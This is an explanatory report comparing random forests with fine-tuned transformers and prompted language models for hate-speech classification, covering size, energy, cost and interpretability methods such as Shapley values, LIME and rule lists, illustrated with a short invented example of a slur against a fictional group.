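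The small neural network takes up 25 MB, more than the forest, but its 2.2 million trainable parameters need only 8.8 MB at 4 bytes each. The file is about three times that size, presumably because it also contains the two running averages that the Adam optimizer keeps for each parameter. These aren't needed after training, and without them the network would be smaller than the forest. Neither model's size includes spaCy, the language software that both need to produce their features.

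Training time is harder to predict than size. Raschka (2018), in *time complexity of tree-based model?*, a post on the scikit-learn mailing list, estimates that it grows in proportion to

$$B \times m \times n \log n$$

for $B$ trees, $m$ features and $n$ texts. (In a forest, the relevant $m$ is closer to the number of features that the software considers at each node.) Going from 24,000 to 48,000 posts should then take 2.1 times as long. In practice it can be worse. When xiaochuany (2025), in *Random forest scaling mini-benchmark*, timed scikit-learn on a six-core desktop computer, doubling a large sample took at least three times as long. The sample size also reached its limit at around 400,000 rows, on a machine with 8 GB of memory.

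Word features take little memory if the software stores only nonzero values. At about 12 bytes per value, 48,000 posts with 40 different words each need 23 MB. A full table with a column for each of 30,298 words would need 11.6 GB, so accidentally converting the features to a full table can crash the program.

A forest of 300 trees, each with up to 20 tests, makes at most 6,000 comparisons to classify a post. RoBERTa needs nearly two million times as many operations. The difference in actual time is much smaller, because GPUs and processors handle RoBERTa's arithmetic very efficiently and the forest's time includes feature extraction. According to scikit-learn's documentation, prediction time grows in proportion to the number of trees. Cutting 300 trees to 100 should therefore save about two thirds of the prediction time, usually with little loss of accuracy.

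### Energy for legal texts

Gultekin, Globo and colleagues (2023), in *An energy-based comparative analysis of common approaches to text classification*, measured energy on the same six legal datasets as Lin and colleagues. They compared BERT with a linear SVM on word counts, and with a second SVM that also used linguistic features, such as grammatical categories and concepts. Their server had a GPU. They measured development (training, validation and testing) separately from the classification of 100 documents:

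| Dataset | Micro-F1, SVM on words | Micro-F1, BERT | Development energy, BERT as a multiple of SVM on words | Seconds per 100 documents, SVM on words | Seconds, SVM with linguistic features | Seconds, BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECtHR A | 0.65 | 0.71 | 38 | 0.5 | 10 | 20 |
| ECtHR B | 0.75 | 0.80 | 40 | 0.4 | 9 | 21 |
| SCOTUS | 0.78 | 0.68 | 15 | 1.4 | 80 | 12 |
| EUR-LEX | 0.71 | 0.71 | 2.6 | 0.1 | 2 | 11 |
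| LEDGAR | 0.88 | 0.88 | 32 | 0.02 | 1 | 12 |
| UNFAIR-ToS | 0.95 | 0.96 | 113 | 0.01 | 0.6 | 11 |

The SVM on words used less energy on every dataset, and it was at least as accurate as BERT on three of the six.

For classification, BERT used between 33 times (SCOTUS) and 3,765 times (UNFAIR-ToS) as much energy as the SVM on words. The larger number is probably misleading. BERT took 11 seconds to classify 100 sentences from terms of service, which average 33 words, and 12 seconds to classify 100 Supreme Court opinions, which average thousands. If the time hardly depends on the length of the text, most of it is probably fixed overhead, such as loading the model. A live service incurs that overhead once and then classifies millions of texts, so the true multiple for short texts is likely to be much lower.

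The linguistic features can eliminate a simple model's speed advantage. They added at most two points of micro-F1, and on SCOTUS they made the SVM nearly seven times slower than BERT. This SVM took about 57 times as long as the SVM trained on words, but its reported energy use was only 4.4 times as high, so the measurement may have missed some of the feature extraction. Gultekin and colleagues work for expert.ai, which makes the software that produces these features.

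### Energy for public comments

In *Comparing energy consumption and accuracy in text classification inference*, Zschache and Hartwig (2025), both at the German Environment Agency, tested models on sorting 378 public comments about the search for a nuclear waste site into 14 categories. They trained simple models on half the comments and tested on the other 189, with ten different splits. The language models had no training on the task and got only a prompt listing the categories.

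The simple models were logistic regression and boosted trees, each with three kinds of feature: word counts, TF-IDF on sequences of two and three characters, and embeddings from a transformer with 278 million parameters. The table shows some of the results on a machine with Nvidia H100 GPUs, with the last column recalculated from the energy for 189 texts:

| Model | Accuracy | Seconds per 189 texts | Watt-hours per 189 texts | Kilowatt-hours per million texts |
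|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, TF-IDF | 0.41 | 0.01 | under 0.01 | under 0.06 |
| Boosted trees, TF-IDF | 0.47 | 0.01 | under 0.01 | under 0.06 |
| Logistic regression, embeddings | 0.57 | 1.64 | 0.12 | 0.6 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion parameters | 0.45 | 36 | 5.58 | 30 |
| Qwen 2.5, 72 billion parameters | 0.51 | 164 | 48.66 | 257 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Llama, 70 billion | 0.46 | 2,543 | 702.06 | 3,715 |

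Logistic regression on embeddings was the most accurate and used about 400 times less energy than the best language model. The DeepSeek model, which reasons before it answers, used 14 times as much energy as the larger Qwen and was less accurate.

That result didn't hold when Zschache and Hartwig repeated the test on four public English datasets, with 200 training texts and 200 test texts each. The best language model beat the best simple model by 2 points for recognising emotions, 5 for news topics, 12 for film reviews and 25 for predicting star ratings on Yelp. Zschache and Hartwig point out that some of these public datasets may have been in the language models' pretraining data, which is less likely for the comments on nuclear waste. The language models are also all old by now, and newer ones would probably be more accurate without training.

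The study includes neither a random forest nor a fine-tuned transformer. Its embedding model is the closest to a fine-tuned transformer in the compute needed to run it. Logistic regression took about 9 milliseconds per text with embeddings on an H100 and about 0.05 milliseconds with TF-IDF. A random forest would probably take closer to 0.05 milliseconds on word features and closer to 9 on embeddings.

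The energy figures for the fastest models are rough. The measuring software, CodeCarbon, records power every 15 seconds, while those models finished in a hundredth of a second. It also had to estimate the processor's power from its specifications, which probably made the simple models look less efficient than they are.

Someone without a power meter can estimate energy from the running time. On the H100 machine, Zschache and Hartwig found that

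$$\text{watt-hours} \approx (0.1 + 0.09 \times \text{GPUs}) \times \text{seconds}$$

For the larger Qwen, which ran on two GPUs for 164 seconds, this gives 46 watt-hours against a measured 48.66. For logistic regression on embeddings, it gives 0.31 watt-hours against a measured 0.12, so it is inaccurate for very short runs. Other machines need their own coefficients. *Towards Sustainable NLP* (Poddar, Koley and colleagues, 2025) also found a very close correlation between running time and energy use, 0.996 for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters.

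Newer hardware doesn't always use less energy. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model needed 5.9 watt-hours for the 189 comments on an H100, but only 2.9 on either of two older or smaller GPUs, and ran faster on them. The H100 used less energy only for the DeepSeek models, which write long outputs. A small classifier might therefore use less energy on a cheaper GPU than a paper reports for the most powerful one available.

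### Fine-tuned transformers and prompted models in 2026

Valdes Gonzalez (2026), in *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification*, put prices on the choice between fine-tuning a small transformer and prompting a large language model. The February 2026 study covers film reviews (IMDB), phrases from film reviews (SST-2), news topics (AG News) and encyclopedia categories (DBPedia). The fine-tuned models ran on a rented server with two virtual processors, 2 GB of memory and no GPU. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 ran on their developers' own systems. The results on two of the datasets, with prompts that contained no examples, were:

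| Dataset | Model | Macro-F1 | Median latency | 95th percentile | Price per million texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | RoBERTa | 0.948 | 622 ms | 1,467 ms | $33 |
| | DistilBERT | 0.927 | 235 ms | 519 ms | $12 |
| | GPT-4o | 0.961 | 345 ms | 546 ms | $843 |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.965 | 1,313 ms | 1,869 ms | $1,175 |
| AG News | RoBERTa | 0.946 | 189 ms | 279 ms | $10 |
| | DistilBERT | 0.941 | 108 ms | 161 ms | $6 |
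| | GPT-4o | 0.879 | 411 ms | 694 ms | $276 |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.914 | 1,435 ms | 2,298 ms | $441 |

The language models were slightly more accurate on the film reviews and clearly less accurate on news topics. On SST-2, BERT and Claude with examples in its prompt both scored 0.944. On DBPedia, BERT and DistilBERT scored 0.994 and the best language model scored 0.988. The two language models are no longer the best available, so the comparison is dated, but it shows how well a small transformer can do with plenty of labelled training data.

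Valdes Gonzalez describes the fine-tuned models as 10 to 100 times cheaper and faster. The price difference is in that range or, on some datasets, even larger, but the fine-tuned models were not always faster. On the long film reviews, GPT-4o was faster than RoBERTa because RoBERTa ran on only two virtual processors, while GPT-4o ran in a data centre. On a GPU, RoBERTa would very likely have been much faster than both of these runs.

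The two processors and the memory cost $53 per million seconds. RoBERTa took 0.622 seconds per film review, so a million reviews cost $33. GPT-4o cost $2.50 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. A review with its prompt had 333 input tokens and the answer had one token, so a million reviews cost $843.

Idle time and labeling costs could narrow the gap. The formula assumes that the server is always busy. If it sits idle 90% of the time and the builder still pays for it, RoBERTa's price rises to $330 per million reviews. The price also excludes labeling. At 10 cents each, the 25,000 training labels for IMDB would cost $2,500, and the builder would have to classify about 3 million reviews before RoBERTa became cheaper than GPT-4o.

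The study did not test a random forest, but the same formula gives a rough estimate of what one would save. If a forest on word features took 10 milliseconds per text on this server, it would cost $0.53 per million texts. RoBERTa cost about $7 per million on SST-2, the dataset with the shortest texts. A platform with a million short posts a day would therefore save about $2,400 a year by using the forest. That is a fraction of one moderator's salary, and RoBERTa makes fewer errors on most hate-speech datasets. The saving matters more for longer texts, much larger platforms, or software that has to run on a phone or inside another program.

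### Features from a large language model

Girón and colleagues report that xList-Hate, an LLM checklist followed by a decision tree, takes 0.167 to 2.704 seconds per text. At those speeds, one GPU would need between 46 hours and 31 days to process a million texts, and a platform that gets a million posts a day would need between 2 and 32 GPUs to keep up. The decision tree accounts for almost none of the time or storage, so reporting only its size or speed would be misleading.

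The random forest is also slower to train. Answering the checklist for 48,000 training posts would take 2 to 36 hours, and this has to be done before the software can grow any trees. Fine-tuning RoBERTa on the same posts takes minutes.

The builder can also pay a provider to produce the features. At the discounted price that Balek and colleagues paid for their Stormfront features, a million texts would cost about $260, many times what RoBERTa cost on the rented server.

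Poddar and colleagues' measurements suggest some ways to reduce energy use. They ran ten language models, with up to 13 billion parameters, on tasks ranging from classification to summarising news articles. Energy use rose roughly in line with the length of both the input and the output, but an additional output token used more energy than an additional input token. GPUs can process the tokens of a prompt in parallel, while a model must generate its output one token at a time.

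With news articles as input, writing two tokens took about 12% more energy than writing one. If each further token adds the same amount, a 30-token answer takes about 4.5 times as much energy as a bare "yes" or "no". The justifications in xList-Hate therefore account for a substantial part of its energy use, and a builder who doesn't need them could test whether the answers are just as accurate without them. Asking all ten questions in one prompt would also save energy, because the model would read the post once instead of ten times, but the answer to one question might then influence the next.

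The difficulty of the question had almost no effect on energy use. When Poddar and colleagues kept the input and output lengths the same, the energy used to sort tweets about vaccines into 12 overlapping categories was within 1% of that used to sort them into three. A builder can therefore choose the question that produces the most useful feature, because an easier question of the same length would save almost no energy.

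### Retraining and the share of pretraining

If a platform with a million posts a day fine-tunes RoBERTa every week on 48,000 posts each time, training needs 2.4 × 10¹⁷ operations a year and classifying the posts needs 4 × 10¹⁸. Retraining is about 6% of the total, so the forest's faster training saves little compute. Faster training matters more to someone who has few texts to classify, or who has to respond to a new slur within the hour without a GPU.

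New labels will often cost more than the computing. Labelling 2,000 new posts a week at 10 cents each costs $10,400 a year. Both models need the labels, so this cost doesn't favour either one unless it needs fewer of them.

Pretraining compute is the hardest to assign to a single project. By the formula above, training the 85 million parameters in RoBERTa-base's layers on two trillion tokens would take about 10²¹ operations, over 200,000 times as many as the fine-tuning run. But a builder who downloads the finished model doesn't repeat this training, and thousands of others use the same model. If 100,000 projects divided the operations equally, each project's share would be 10¹⁶, about twice its own fine-tuning run but far less than a year of predictions on a busy platform.

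Nobody knows how many projects use a given pretrained model, which is partly why Zschache and Hartwig left pretraining out of their comparison. The simplest approach is to leave it out of the builder's totals and say so. A study of environmental effects may include a share of pretraining, but it must then also include a share for any forest that uses embeddings or a language model's answers. Only a forest whose features come from counting and word lists has no pretraining to include.

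## What a random forest explains about its decisions

People often choose a random forest over a transformer because they expect to be able to explain its decisions. Whether they can do so depends on what they want to know. An auditor may want to understand the whole model well enough to predict what it will do with any text. Someone whose post was removed wants to know why the software flagged it, and perhaps what to change so that it can stay up.

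A reader can answer all of these questions from a single small tree. Anyone can read every branch of the toy tree for the Norlander post. The post's path shows that it scored 0.92 because it had an animal comparison and a call to expel, though no slur. The leaf on the other side of the last test shows the score without the call to expel.

A forest of 300 trees with 10,000 nodes each has 3 million nodes, and one post goes through up to 6,000 tests. No single path accounts for the score, because the score is an average. *A survey and taxonomy of methods interpreting random forest models* (Haddouchi and Berrado, 2024) reviews 59 methods for interpreting these forests. Haddouchi and Berrado point out that how a forest is built is easy to understand, but that the finished forest counts as a black box because it has so many deep trees.

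Finding the smallest change to an input that would flip a decision is also harder for a forest than for a single tree. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) shows that for a single tree, the time needed grows manageably with the tree's size. For a large group of trees that vote, the problem is NP-complete even if each tree is tiny, so probably no method is fast in every case. With only a few trees, the problem is manageable.

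These are worst cases, and moderation is often easier. There are only 2,048 ways to keep or delete the 11 words of the Norlander post, and software can score them all. But if the change can involve any two of 30,298 word features, there are 459 million pairs to try.

### Which features matter overall

The most common summary of a forest is impurity-based importance. For each feature, the software takes the reduction in Gini impurity at every node that tests it and weights it by the share of training texts that reach the node. It adds these up within each tree and averages the totals over the trees. In the earlier example, the animal comparison reduced impurity by 0.080 at the top node, which every text reaches, so it gets 0.080 from that tree. If the tree also tested for a slur at a node reached by 20% of the texts and reduced impurity there by 0.05, the slur feature would get 0.01.

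This measure favours features with many possible values, because they offer more cut-off points and so more chances of a good split by luck. Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2007), in *Bias in random forest variable importance measures*, showed this with simulated data in which none of the five features was related to the outcome. One was continuous, and the others had 2, 4, 10 and 20 categories. Over 1,000 simulations, the continuous feature and those with many categories had much higher importance on average. In a harmful-text forest, text length would have the same advantage over a yes-or-no feature such as "group named". Nembrini, König and Wright (2018), in *The revival of the Gini importance?*, offer a corrected version that is almost as fast.

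To measure permutation importance, the tester shuffles one feature's values among the test texts and records how much accuracy falls. If it falls from 89% to 84%, the feature's importance is 5 points. In the same simulations, the average importance was close to zero for all five useless features, as it should be. But the results varied more for features with many categories, so a single result can still be misleading.

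Permutation importance can understate or overstate the importance of correlated features. If a forest uses both the word "vermin" and the word pair "are vermin", shuffling one leaves the other intact, so both may look unimportant. If a forest uses both a count of slurs and a yes-or-no feature for any slur, shuffling the count creates posts with a count of three but a "no" for any slur. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) finds that forests predict badly for combinations so unlike their training data, which makes correlated features look more important than they are. Foote and Krizanc (2025), in *TRIP*, offer a statistical test that detects when such predictions have made the scores unreliable.

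*Conditional variable importance for random forests* (Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues, 2008) proposes one remedy, a conditional form of shuffling that takes the correlated features into account. It comes closer to measuring what a feature adds once the others are known. *The behaviour of random forest permutation-based variable importance measures under predictor correlation* argues that, in genetics, whether this is the right measure depends on the purpose. A builder who wants to drop redundant features needs the conditional version, but an auditor looking for anything that carries information about authors' identity would probably want the whole group of correlated features to rank high.

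### Credit for a single decision

Neither measure explains why the forest flagged a particular post. Shapley values, which come from game theory, divide the difference between the post's score and the average score among the features. The software reveals the features one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much the expected score moves when feature $i$ appears. With $M$ features there are $M!$ orders, so the value for feature $i$ is

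$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{M!}\sum_{\pi}\left[f(B_\pi \text{ and } i) - f(B_\pi)\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is one of the orders, $B_\pi$ is the group of features that come before $i$ in that order, and $f$ is the expected score when only the features in the brackets are known.

Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, illustrate this with a tree that predicts disease from fever and cough. Suppose a similar tree scores a post 0.80 if it contains both an animal comparison and a call to expel people, and 0 otherwise. Each feature appears in half of all posts, independently of the other. The expected score is 0.20 when neither feature's presence is known, 0.40 when one is known to be present, and 0.80 when both are.

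| Order | Animal comparison adds | Call to expel adds |
|---|---|---|
| Animal comparison first | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Call to expel first | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The two values add up to 0.60, the difference between 0.80 and 0.20. When Lundberg and colleagues asked 34 people to divide the credit in the fever and cough version, an equal split was the most common answer.

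However, a Shapley value doesn't show what to change. The animal comparison has a value of 0.30, but removing it would lower the post's score by 0.80, to zero.

The same example shows that a feature's impurity-based importance can fall when the tree depends on it more. Suppose an animal comparison now adds a further 0.10 to the score, whether or not there is a call to expel. The software then tests for the comparison first instead of second. With variance as the measure of impurity, the comparison's share of the total importance falls from 67% to 44%. Its Shapley value for a post with both features correctly rises from 0.30 to 0.35.

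Many orders put the same group of features before $i$, so the software can handle those orders together, but even then the calculation takes about twice as long with every added feature. Lundberg and colleagues' algorithm, TreeSHAP, computes the exact values for $T$ trees with $L$ leaves and depth $D$ in time proportional to $TLD^2$. It explained a prediction from 1,000 boosted trees of depth 10 in 0.08 seconds. For 300 trees with 5,000 leaves and 20 levels, $TLD^2$ is 600 million, or 100,000 times the 6,000 comparisons needed to compute the score. A busy platform might therefore calculate explanations only for posts it removes.

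(TreeSHAP relies on the forest's score being an average of the trees' scores. Bassan and colleagues prove that Shapley values are hard to compute when trees vote instead.)

### When features overlap

TreeSHAP comes in two versions, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) warns that they produce different results when features are correlated. The path-dependent version fills in an unknown feature using the training texts that reached that point in the tree, while the interventional version draws from a whole reference set.

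Take the original tree again, with the animal comparison tested first. Half of all posts still have each feature, but now 80% of the posts with an animal comparison also contain a call to expel. If only the animal comparison is known, the expected score is 0.8 × 0.80 = 0.64 in the path-dependent version and 0.5 × 0.80 = 0.40 in the interventional one. For a post with both features, the Shapley values come out as follows:

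| Version | Animal comparison | Call to expel |
|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent | 0.36 | 0.12 |
| Interventional | 0.24 | 0.24 |

So for the same post and the same tree, the animal comparison is either three times as important as the call to expel or equally important. Each result is correct under its own definition of importance, and anyone who publishes such numbers should say which definition they used.

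Shapley values also divide the credit for shared information among all the features that carry it, as *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) explains. If "vermin" is part of five n-gram features and each gets a value of 0.06, none of them may rank in the top ten, although together they contribute 0.30. Adding up the values of overlapping n-grams before ranking is a rough fix.

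A feature can have a nonzero Shapley value even if it adds no information to the other features. *MinShap* (2026) gives an example with three features in a chain, where each after the first is the previous one plus noise and the outcome depends only on the last. The first two add nothing once the last is known, but their Shapley values are 11% and 28% of the total. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) reports that two highly correlated features sometimes get Shapley values with opposite signs, and recommends checking the correlations as well.

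Shapley values can also be unstable. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) keeps a tree's structure fixed and examines how a few extra training examples with unknown labels could change each leaf's score. A leaf with 4 harmful posts out of 5 scores 0.80, but two more posts could move the score to between 0.57 (4/7) and 0.86 (6/7). For a leaf with 46 out of 50, the range is only 0.88 to 0.92. Shapley values are weighted sums of the leaf scores, so a larger minimum leaf size should make explanations more stable. Retraining can also change the tests in the trees, which a builder can check by training several forests with different seeds and comparing their top features.

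### Whether people understand the named features

All of this depends on people understanding the features. Wang, Xu and Yang (2026), in *Interpretable Discriminative Text Representations via Agreement and Label Disentanglement*, tested this with 232 human raters in May 2026. They argue that a feature should have a definition that different people apply in the same way, and shouldn't simply restate the label.

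They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the share of texts on which two raters agree and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. If two raters agree on 85% of texts and chance alone would give 50%, kappa is 0.70, the pass mark that Wang and colleagues used.

In this method, one language model proposes features by comparing similar texts with opposite labels. Two other models then apply each feature's definition separately, and the software keeps a feature only if the two models agree well enough on it and it improves the predictions. The comparison method was the Text Bottleneck Model, in which a single language model both proposes the concepts and applies them.

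Of the raters, 194 applied the definitions to texts from two tasks, detecting sarcasm and recognising science and technology news. At least three people applied each definition to the same 25 texts. The average kappas were:

| Task | Who is compared | Screened features | Text Bottleneck concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm | two people | 0.69 | 0.27 |
| | people and language model | 0.99 | 0.26 |
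| Science and technology news | two people | 0.68 | 0.45 |
| | people and language model | 0.84 | 0.43 |

The other 38 raters judged how much each feature revealed the label, on a scale from 1 (heavily) to 5 (not at all). The screened features had higher average ratings on all ten tasks in the study, by as much as 2.17 points. One Text Bottleneck concept for recognising sports news, "mention of athlete or sports team", explains almost nothing, even though it got 97% balanced accuracy (the average of the recall on each class) on its own.

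Many of the screened features are simple text patterns that software can search for, such as whether a text contains a final game score. On the science and technology task, five features that require reading were rated by enough people to measure agreement. The average kappa for these features was 0.39 between people and 0.75 between the language models. Agreement between two language models on a definition is therefore weak evidence that people will agree on it.

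The readable features were also less accurate than embeddings. Across the ten tasks, the average balanced accuracy was 0.708 for the screened features, 0.707 for the Text Bottleneck Model and 0.782 for boosted trees on embeddings. Finding the features took 3 to 10 hours and $5 to $15 per 1,000 texts.

None of the ten tasks involved detecting hate speech, where many useful features require judgement. One question in xList-Hate is whether a member of the group would reasonably feel attacked, and people may well disagree about the answer. A builder can check for such disagreement by asking three colleagues to apply each definition to 25 posts.

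### Features that stand in for dialect or identity

A feature with a clear meaning can still carry information about who wrote the text. Suppose a forest uses the number of nonstandard spellings, which are common in the writing of people who speak some dialect. If annotators wrongly labelled many of these speakers' training posts as abusive, the forest will tend to give their harmless posts higher abuse scores. Its explanation will list "nonstandard spellings", which sounds neutral. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, makes a similar point about college admissions, where reasons such as "leadership" have often disguised racial or gender discrimination.

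An auditor is more likely to notice this in the classifier's errors than in its explanations. Suppose the forest flags 60 of 1,000 harmless posts in the dialect and 20 of 1,000 other harmless posts. The false-positive rates are 6% and 2%, a gap of more than four standard errors. A common alternative is the demographic parity difference, which Liyanage and Thayasivam (2025), in *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability*, define as

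$$\left|\Pr(\text{flagged} \mid \text{group } 0) - \Pr(\text{flagged} \mid \text{group } 1)\right|$$

This measure counts all posts, so it also reflects any real difference in how much harmful text the groups write. False-positive rates avoid that problem if the test labels are accurate.

To find the feature responsible, the auditor can write the same harmless message with and without the dialect's spellings and compare the scores. They can also retrain the forest without the suspected feature. If the gap remains, other features may carry the same information, which the auditor can check by training a classifier to predict the dialect from them.

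These tests have to use the classifier itself. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, describes what can go wrong otherwise. The news organisation ProPublica built a simple approximation of COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. The approximation depended on race, and ProPublica concluded that COMPAS did too. But age and criminal history correlate with race, so COMPAS could have produced the same pattern without using race at all. (That wouldn't make its effects fair, but it matters for anyone trying to fix them.)

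### More transparent models

If a builder wants people to be able to follow the whole model, the simplest of several alternatives to a forest is one small tree. This makes most sense with a few reliable features, because the single tree in Nguyen and colleagues' clinical-training study did about as well as the forest when the features were human ratings, but worse when they were noisy predictions.

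A sparse linear model adds up points for a few features. Rudin's example uses five items, such as an age of 18 to 24, to predict whether someone released from prison will be arrested within three years. Four items add one point each and one subtracts a point. A total of 0 means a risk of 27%, and a total of 4 means 95%. A moderator could apply a score like this by hand. The training software chooses whole-number points that minimise the prediction loss plus a penalty for every item used.

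An explainable boosting machine replaces the fixed points with a curve for each feature:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_i f_i(x_i) + \sum_{i,j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

Here $p$ is the score, and the last sum covers a few pairs of features that matter in combination. The software learns the curves by boosting. It trains a small tree on one feature at a time and cycles through the features many times. Each finished curve is a lookup table that a person can plot, and a prediction is the sum of the values looked up.

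On three standard datasets about income, heart disease and card fraud, Liyanage and Thayasivam report AUCs of 0.928, 0.898 and 0.981 for these machines and 0.903, 0.890 and 0.950 for random forests. None of these is a text dataset. A person could look through all the curves for 20 named features, but nobody would do so for 30,000 n-grams.

They also tuned the income model with a penalty on the demographic parity difference between men and women. Sex fell from fourth to tenth in feature importance, and the AUC hardly changed. The lower rank doesn't show that the model treats men and women more equally, because features such as occupation can carry some of the same information.

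The alternative that comes closest to a written moderation policy is a list of rules. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, use such lists to work out how individual annotators decide what is unsafe. They call the result an annotator policy model. The inputs are 483 yes-or-no concepts, such as "weaponry" and "drug acquisition", and a text counts as unsafe if it matches any one rule. GPT-4o's labels on chatbot answers about drugs and weapons led to 12 rules, including these:

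- weaponry
- evasion techniques
- substances AND drug consumption methods
- negotiation AND drug acquisition

The 12 rules matched 81% of GPT-4o's labels and identified 75% of the answers it had labeled unsafe. Across five language models and two datasets, the rules matched 71% to 83% of the labels.

A reader can spot a bad rule immediately. On a second dataset, one of the rules for GPT-4o was "vaccination", so a classifier built from that list would flag any text about vaccination. A forest could contain the same mistake, but it would be harder to spot because it would be spread over hundreds of trees. The rules are still only as clear as their inputs, and here the software decided whether a concept was present by comparing embeddings, which nobody can check by reading.

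Oesterling and colleagues also learned rules for 123 people who had each rated 350 chatbot conversations. They compared these with rules learned from expert labels and found that some people had judged the user's messages, although the task was to judge the chatbot's reply. Others thought it unsafe for the chatbot to change the subject instead of objecting. Clearer instructions would deal with the first problem, but the second is a gap in the policy. Training a forest on majority votes mixes the two.

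### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models and not black boxes with explanations added afterwards. The argument has several premises:

1. **Interpretable models are often just as accurate.** With well-chosen, meaningful features, Rudin finds little difference between simple and complex models. In data from one Florida county, three rules about age, sex and past offences predicted arrests about as well as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors.
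2. **There is a reason to expect this.** When many different models fit the data about equally well, at least one of them is probably simple. Rudin calls this group of good models the Rashomon set.
3. **Post-hoc explanations are partly wrong.** An explanation that matched the model perfectly could replace it. One that matches it 90% of the time is wrong for a tenth of cases, and nobody knows which.
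4. **Explanations leave out too much.** A map of where an image classifier "looked" can be nearly the same for "husky" and for "flute".
5. **People can't combine a black box with what they know.** COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current crime, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't realise this.
6. **Complicated models invite mistakes.** If each of 130 entries has a 1% chance of a typing error, 73% of forms contain at least one.

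Rudin's claim about accuracy is weaker for harmful text because it applies to structured data with meaningful features, which someone has to build from each post. The readable features in Wang and colleagues' study scored about 7 points lower than embeddings, and fine-tuned transformers usually beat simple models on hate speech. The Rashomon argument doesn't help if no simple model using the available features is among the accurate ones.

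The argument about outside knowledge applies more directly. A moderator who knows that two users are friends joking with each other can discount "animal comparison" in a short list of points, but can't do much with that knowledge if shown only a score of 0.80.

Rudin proposes banning black-box models for certain high-stakes decisions wherever an interpretable model does as well. A weaker proposal would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. This requirement seems easy to justify for moderation, since training a small tree and a sparse linear model takes very little compute.

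None of this supports choosing a 300-tree forest over RoBERTa. Rudin counts random forests among the complex models, along with neural networks.

### Lipton's objection

Lipton, writing two years earlier, disputes that simple kinds of model are automatically interpretable. The word has at least three meanings, and a model can qualify under one and fail under another:

- **Simulatability:** a person can work through the whole calculation in a reasonable time.
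- **Decomposability:** every input, parameter and step has a meaning that a person can grasp.
- **Algorithmic transparency:** people understand how the training behaves, for example that it always reaches the same solution.

A linear model with 30,298 word weights is too big for anyone to grasp as a whole, although a person could add up the 11 weights that apply to the Norlander post. A forest trained on embeddings isn't decomposable, because its inputs have no readable meaning. Lipton argues that a deep tree or an unwieldy list of rules can be less transparent than a compact neural network.

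A weight can mislead even when it is easy to read. In Lipton's example, vaccination can appear to raise or lower the risk of flu, depending on whether the model also includes old age and weak immunity. The weight for "said" in a hate-speech model could also change sign if the builder adds a feature for quotation marks.

Much of this is compatible with Rudin, who also wants models with few terms and thinks each field needs its own definition of interpretability. Lipton and Rudin differ more over post-hoc explanations. Lipton warns that these can be plausible but false, though he thinks they can be useful and that anyone who offers one should state its purpose and show that it works. He also thinks giving up accuracy for transparency needs a good reason. Rudin would keep post-hoc explanations out of high-stakes decisions.

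## What can be explained about a fine-tuned transformer, and how the two compare

A fine-tuned transformer has no named features, so people need a post-hoc method to explain its decisions. Most of these methods give each word a number for how much it contributed to the score. These numbers help people find the model's mistakes, but different methods often disagree about the same decision, and nobody can tell which is right from the numbers alone. A random forest trained on named features is easier to audit and correct, though its advantage for a single decision is smaller than people tend to expect.

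### Giving each word a number

Suppose a transformer gives "Norlanders are rats" a score of 0.90, and gives these scores when software leaves out some of the words:

| Words kept | Score |
|---|---|
| none | 0.04 |
| Norlanders | 0.08 |
| are | 0.06 |
| rats | 0.28 |
| Norlanders are | 0.10 |
| are rats | 0.30 |
| Norlanders rats | 0.88 |
| Norlanders are rats | 0.90 |

The simplest method deletes one word at a time and measures how much the score falls. Without "rats" it falls by 0.80, without "Norlanders" by 0.60, and without "are" by 0.02. These drops add up to 1.42, more than the whole score, because the two nouns raise the score mostly in combination and deleting either one removes that combined effect. The method can also understate the importance of words that duplicate each other. In "Norlanders are rats and vermin", deleting either insult might hardly change the score because the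 other remains.

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, deletes several words at once:

1. Make many copies of the text, each with a random selection of words missing.
2. Score every copy with the transformer.
3. Give more weight to the copies that are closer to the original.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the score from which words are present. Its coefficients are the explanation.

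Shapley values divide the credit for a transformer's prediction among the words of the text, as they do among a forest's features. TreeSHAP works only on trees, and a 30-word text has over a billion versions with words missing, so in practice the software estimates the values from a sample of those versions.

The example is short enough to calculate all three exactly. For LIME, assume that each missing word halves a copy's weight:

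| Method | Norlanders | are | rats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting one word | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.80 |
| LIME | 0.41 | 0.02 | 0.61 |
| Shapley values | 0.32 | 0.02 | 0.52 |

The Shapley values add up to 0.86, the difference between the full sentence's score and the score with no words. LIME's numbers depend on how it weights the eight versions of the sentence, and would match the Shapley values here if all eight counted equally.

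These methods need only the classifier's scores, so they work on a random forest too. Integrated Gradients doesn't, because it uses the slope of the score, and a forest's score changes in jumps. If $x$ holds the embeddings of the text and $x'$ is a neutral baseline, such as all zeros, the contribution of entry $i$ is

$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

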